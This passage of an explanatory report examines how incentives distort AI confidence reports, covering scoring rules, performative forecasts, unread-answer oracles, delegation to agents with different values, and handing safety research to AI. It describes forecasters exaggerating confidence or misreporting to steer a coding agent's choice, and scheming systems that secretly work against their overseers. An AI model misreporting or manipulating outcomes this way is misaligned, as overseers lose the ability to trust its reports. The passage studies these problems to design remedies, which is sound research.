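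Some of this exaggeration may come from the reporting rather than from what the model believes. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) argue that models overstate their certainty under pressure even when their internal belief hasn't changed. They located patterns of internal activity that control the answer a model gives, the confidence it states and the caveats it adds. Control over stated confidence was the weakest of the three. If it became reliable, a developer could hold a model's stated confidence steady when only the incentives changed.

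### What a scoring rule can and can't repair

A proper scoring rule gives a reporter with no other stake a reason to be honest. If the reporter has another stake, its best report depends on both that stake and the score. Suppose the second model receives a penalty of (r − p)² for reporting r when its credence is p, and gains 0.2r because higher reports lead to more merges. Its best report is then p + 0.1. Making the penalty ten times larger reduces the exaggeration to 0.01, but no finite penalty removes it.

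An all-or-nothing decision is harder to protect from a reporter with its own aims. Suppose the coding agent merges any patch with a report of at least 75%, and a merge is worth 0.04 points to the second model. If the second model's credence is p, raising its report to 75% lowers its expected score by (0.75 − p)², which is less than 0.04 whenever p is between 55% and 75%. The second model therefore reports 75% for every credence in that range, and the coding agent can't recover the original credence by subtracting a constant.

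A scoring rule also needs an observed outcome and someone who controls the reward. If a patch is rejected, its outcome may never be observed. The user in the confidence game can penalize a bad forecast only by not hiring the agent again.

A badly designed score can create the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that most tests reward bluffing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". The paper proposes stating a confidence target in the instructions. For a target of 75%, a right answer could earn one point and a wrong one could lose three, so that answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% confident. This makes it worthwhile to admit ignorance, but a receiver learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below 75%.

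### When the honest forecast gets the worst score

Suppose the second model's only aim is a good Brier score, but people act on its forecasts. It forecasts whether a software migration will be finished this week, and the team assigns more agents to the work when the forecast probability is higher. If the model reports p, the probability of finishing becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. The report is accurate only if p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which means p must be 50%.

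| Report | Resulting probability of finishing | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The one accurate report has the worst expected score. If the forecaster reports p and the resulting probability is q, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster's choice of p now affects both terms, and the second is smaller when the outcome is easier to predict. The forecaster gets the same expected score from reporting 0% or 100%, but reporting 0% probably leaves the migration unfinished, while reporting 100% probably gets it done. A receiver that hears "100%" and knows how forecasts affect the work should assign a probability of 80%.

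Weaker influence can still distort the report. If reporting p makes the event's probability 0.49 + 0.3p, the accurate report is 70%, but the best-scoring one is 85%, which makes the true probability 74.5%. Reporting 85% lowers the model's expected penalty only from 0.210 to 0.201, but a model optimizing for the score would still do it.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that every strictly proper scoring rule fails to reward accurate reports most in some cases where a forecast can change the outcome. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring report is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. Chan had also found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) that such rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

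Oesterheld and colleagues found that a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to accurate as desired for yes-or-no questions, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. No scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even for yes-or-no questions, the rule must penalize the same error exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on the score might learn to forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%.

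How a forecaster is trained affects whether it has an incentive to manipulate the outcome. Suppose its developers repeatedly train it to match the results of its previous forecasts, without rewarding it for changing those results. If it starts by reporting 90%, the probability of finishing is 74%, so it learns to report 74%. The probability then falls to 64%, then 59%, and the reports gradually approach 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to accurate forecasts. Hudson warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that the incentive to manipulate could return if a model searches for the report with the best expected score, or if developers keep whichever models score best.

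### Forecasts for each option

Sometimes no single forecast can be accurate, because the forecast changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine officials who impose social distancing if a forecaster gives a wave of Covid-19 cases more than a 50% probability. The wave is certain without distancing, and distancing prevents it. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the wave, and any other forecast lets it happen, so the forecast is wrong either way. The forecaster can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each option, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. These forecasts stay accurate no matter who reads them, as long as they affect the number of cases only through the officials' decision.

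The forecaster may still gain by steering that decision. Hudson retells a 2010 example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to software patches. Patch A has a 50% chance of fixing a bug and patch B has a 25% chance. The coding agent will apply whichever patch gets the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the coding agent applies A, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it gives A only 20%, the coding agent applies B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The coding agent doesn't discover the lie because it never tries A.

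Hudson's remedy is to have two forecasters compete, with each one's score reduced by the other's. The coding agent uses the more favourable forecast for each patch. If one forecaster gives A 20% and the other honestly gives it 50%, the coding agent applies A. The honest forecaster wins on average, with an expected penalty of 0.25 against the other's 0.34. Steering the coding agent to a more predictable patch no longer helps, because it makes the task easier for both forecasters by the same amount. Hudson proves that the coding agent then applies the better patch if both forecasters know the true probabilities and care only about their scores. If both also gained from merges, they could still have a reason to exaggerate together.

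Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability from the score. In the migration example, this means penalizing only (p − q)². If the same forecast led to two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, each recorded as 1 or 0, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) would equal that penalty on average. This could work for a forecast shown to many similar teams, but a single migration has only one outcome.

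### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes rewarding a system only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, an answer is hidden from everyone, and an automatic process scores it once the outcome is known. The system gets no reward for answers people read, so it can't gain by influencing them. Its best strategy is always to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

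The probability of an outcome if nobody sees the forecast may not be what the reader needs to know. If the migration had a 35% chance of finishing with no forecast, the system would report 35%, but the chance would rise to 41% once the team read the report. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small network to predict the profits of fictional companies. A company that would have made 6 if nobody saw the forecast made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts nobody saw, but not on public ones.

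Such forecasts are most useful as warnings, because people want to prevent what they predict. "This patch will delete customer data if nobody intervenes" is valuable even though someone will intervene. But to score the system, the team would occasionally have to leave a warning unread and let the patch run. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which warnings go unread only in the world model that the system uses for planning. The team no longer has to discard real warnings, but the forecast depends on how well the model represents a world in which the warning goes unread.

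The original method is also hard to use with several agents. If the team hides one model's answer and then asks a second model the same question, the first model's reward depends on what happens after people read the second model's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that nobody should ask the question again after hiding an answer. A pipeline of agents that share estimates would routinely break this rule.

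### Delegating to an agent with different values

Aims that can distort a reporter's forecasts can also distort its decisions. Herrmann and colleagues ask when one should still let such an agent decide. They assume that both parties maximize expected utility, meaning each assigns a probability and a value to every outcome and picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability.

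Being willing to hand over *every* decision is very demanding. Suppose the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, to hand over every decision in a rich enough range, you must share the agent's preferences once you know its beliefs and values. If you would then strictly prefer one option to another, the agent must prefer it too. Otherwise, there could be a choice between those two options that matters only when the agent has exactly those beliefs and values, and you would do better to make that choice yourself. If you and the agent have the same values, the condition for handing over every decision is total trust.

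Letting an agent choose for you can require much less of it than adopting its probabilities does. Take the underconfident agent in their rain example, which reports 60% when rain is certain and 40% when dry weather is certain. Suppose you start at 50%, and a ticket pays a dollar if it rains. Before you know the ticket's price or the agent's credence, you must choose whether you or the agent will decide whether to buy it.

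| Ticket price | What the agent does | Your average gain if it decides | Your average gain if you decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 cents | Always buys | 50 cents minus the price | The same |
| 40 to 60 cents | Buys only when it will rain | 20 to 30 cents | 0 to 10 cents |
| Above 60 cents | Never buys | Nothing | Nothing |

You should let the agent decide whether to buy the ticket, whatever the price. This holds even though, if you learned that the agent's probability was 60%, you would pay 90 cents for the ticket and the agent would refuse it at that price.

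In that example the two of you disagree only about probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues give another in which the values differ. A box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225 with equal probability. Alice cares only about the average amount, which is −$12.50, so she would leave the box shut. Bob values money by its square root, so −$400 counts as −20 and $225 as 15. He learns one amount that the box doesn't hold. If that amount is −$400, he opens the box, as Alice would. If it is $25, he also opens the box, but Alice would refuse because the average is then −$25.

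Bob's decisions would earn Alice about $23 on average, compared with $29 from someone with his information and her values. She should therefore delegate if Bob charges $10. Herrmann and colleagues mistakenly conclude that she should still delegate at a fee of $50, which is more than his decisions earn her. They score leaving a −$400 box shut as avoiding a $450 loss, which credits Bob with saving Alice his own fee. With a smaller fee, the broader point still holds that an agent with the wrong values can be worth using if it knows enough that you don't.

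Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often don't maximize expected utility. A language model's choices may depend on the wording of the options, in which case it has no single ranking to compare with yours. Herrmann and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on the difficulty of assessing an agent, since one with stable, known preferences should be easier to assess.

### Handing over safety research

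A team that let AI systems run its safety research would hand over a very wide range of decisions. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, considers an extreme version in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and choosing strategy. Redwood thinks this is dangerous but may eventually be the best option for people who have run out of time.

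The essay sets two broad requirements. The systems must not be scheming, that is, secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must also be competent and faithful on work whose results are hard to check, such as deciding whether a new system is safe or when to slow down. Redwood Research mostly assumes that someone else has dealt with scheming, and with systems that behave differently when they notice a test. These are large assumptions, since a scheming system could distort its reports far more skilfully than the models in the confidence game.

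The second requirement rules out many of the remedies in this section. Scoring rules require a known outcome, and recalibration requires a record of similar cases. For a judgment that a much more capable successor will be safe, neither may be available until it is too late to use them.

Redwood Research's main hope is that imperfect first systems, if they are good enough, will make the next generation more trustworthy, and that generation will do the same for its successor. Its essay calls the range of good enough starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". From such a start, the essay estimates a better than 90% chance that the systems would manage the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month, over other dangers. This estimate is a judgment rather than a measured result, and the essay says it is unclear how easy the basin is to reach, or even whether it exists.

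This is less demanding than Herrmann and colleagues' condition for handing over every decision, because a team under pressure only needs the AI systems to do better overall than its alternatives. But the team may not be able to regain control if it misjudges that comparison. Redwood Research therefore prefers to start with systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, since they should be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. It also describes partial deference, in which people keep the decisions they don't yet trust AI systems to make. For instance, a team could let the systems run experiments but choose the strategy itself.
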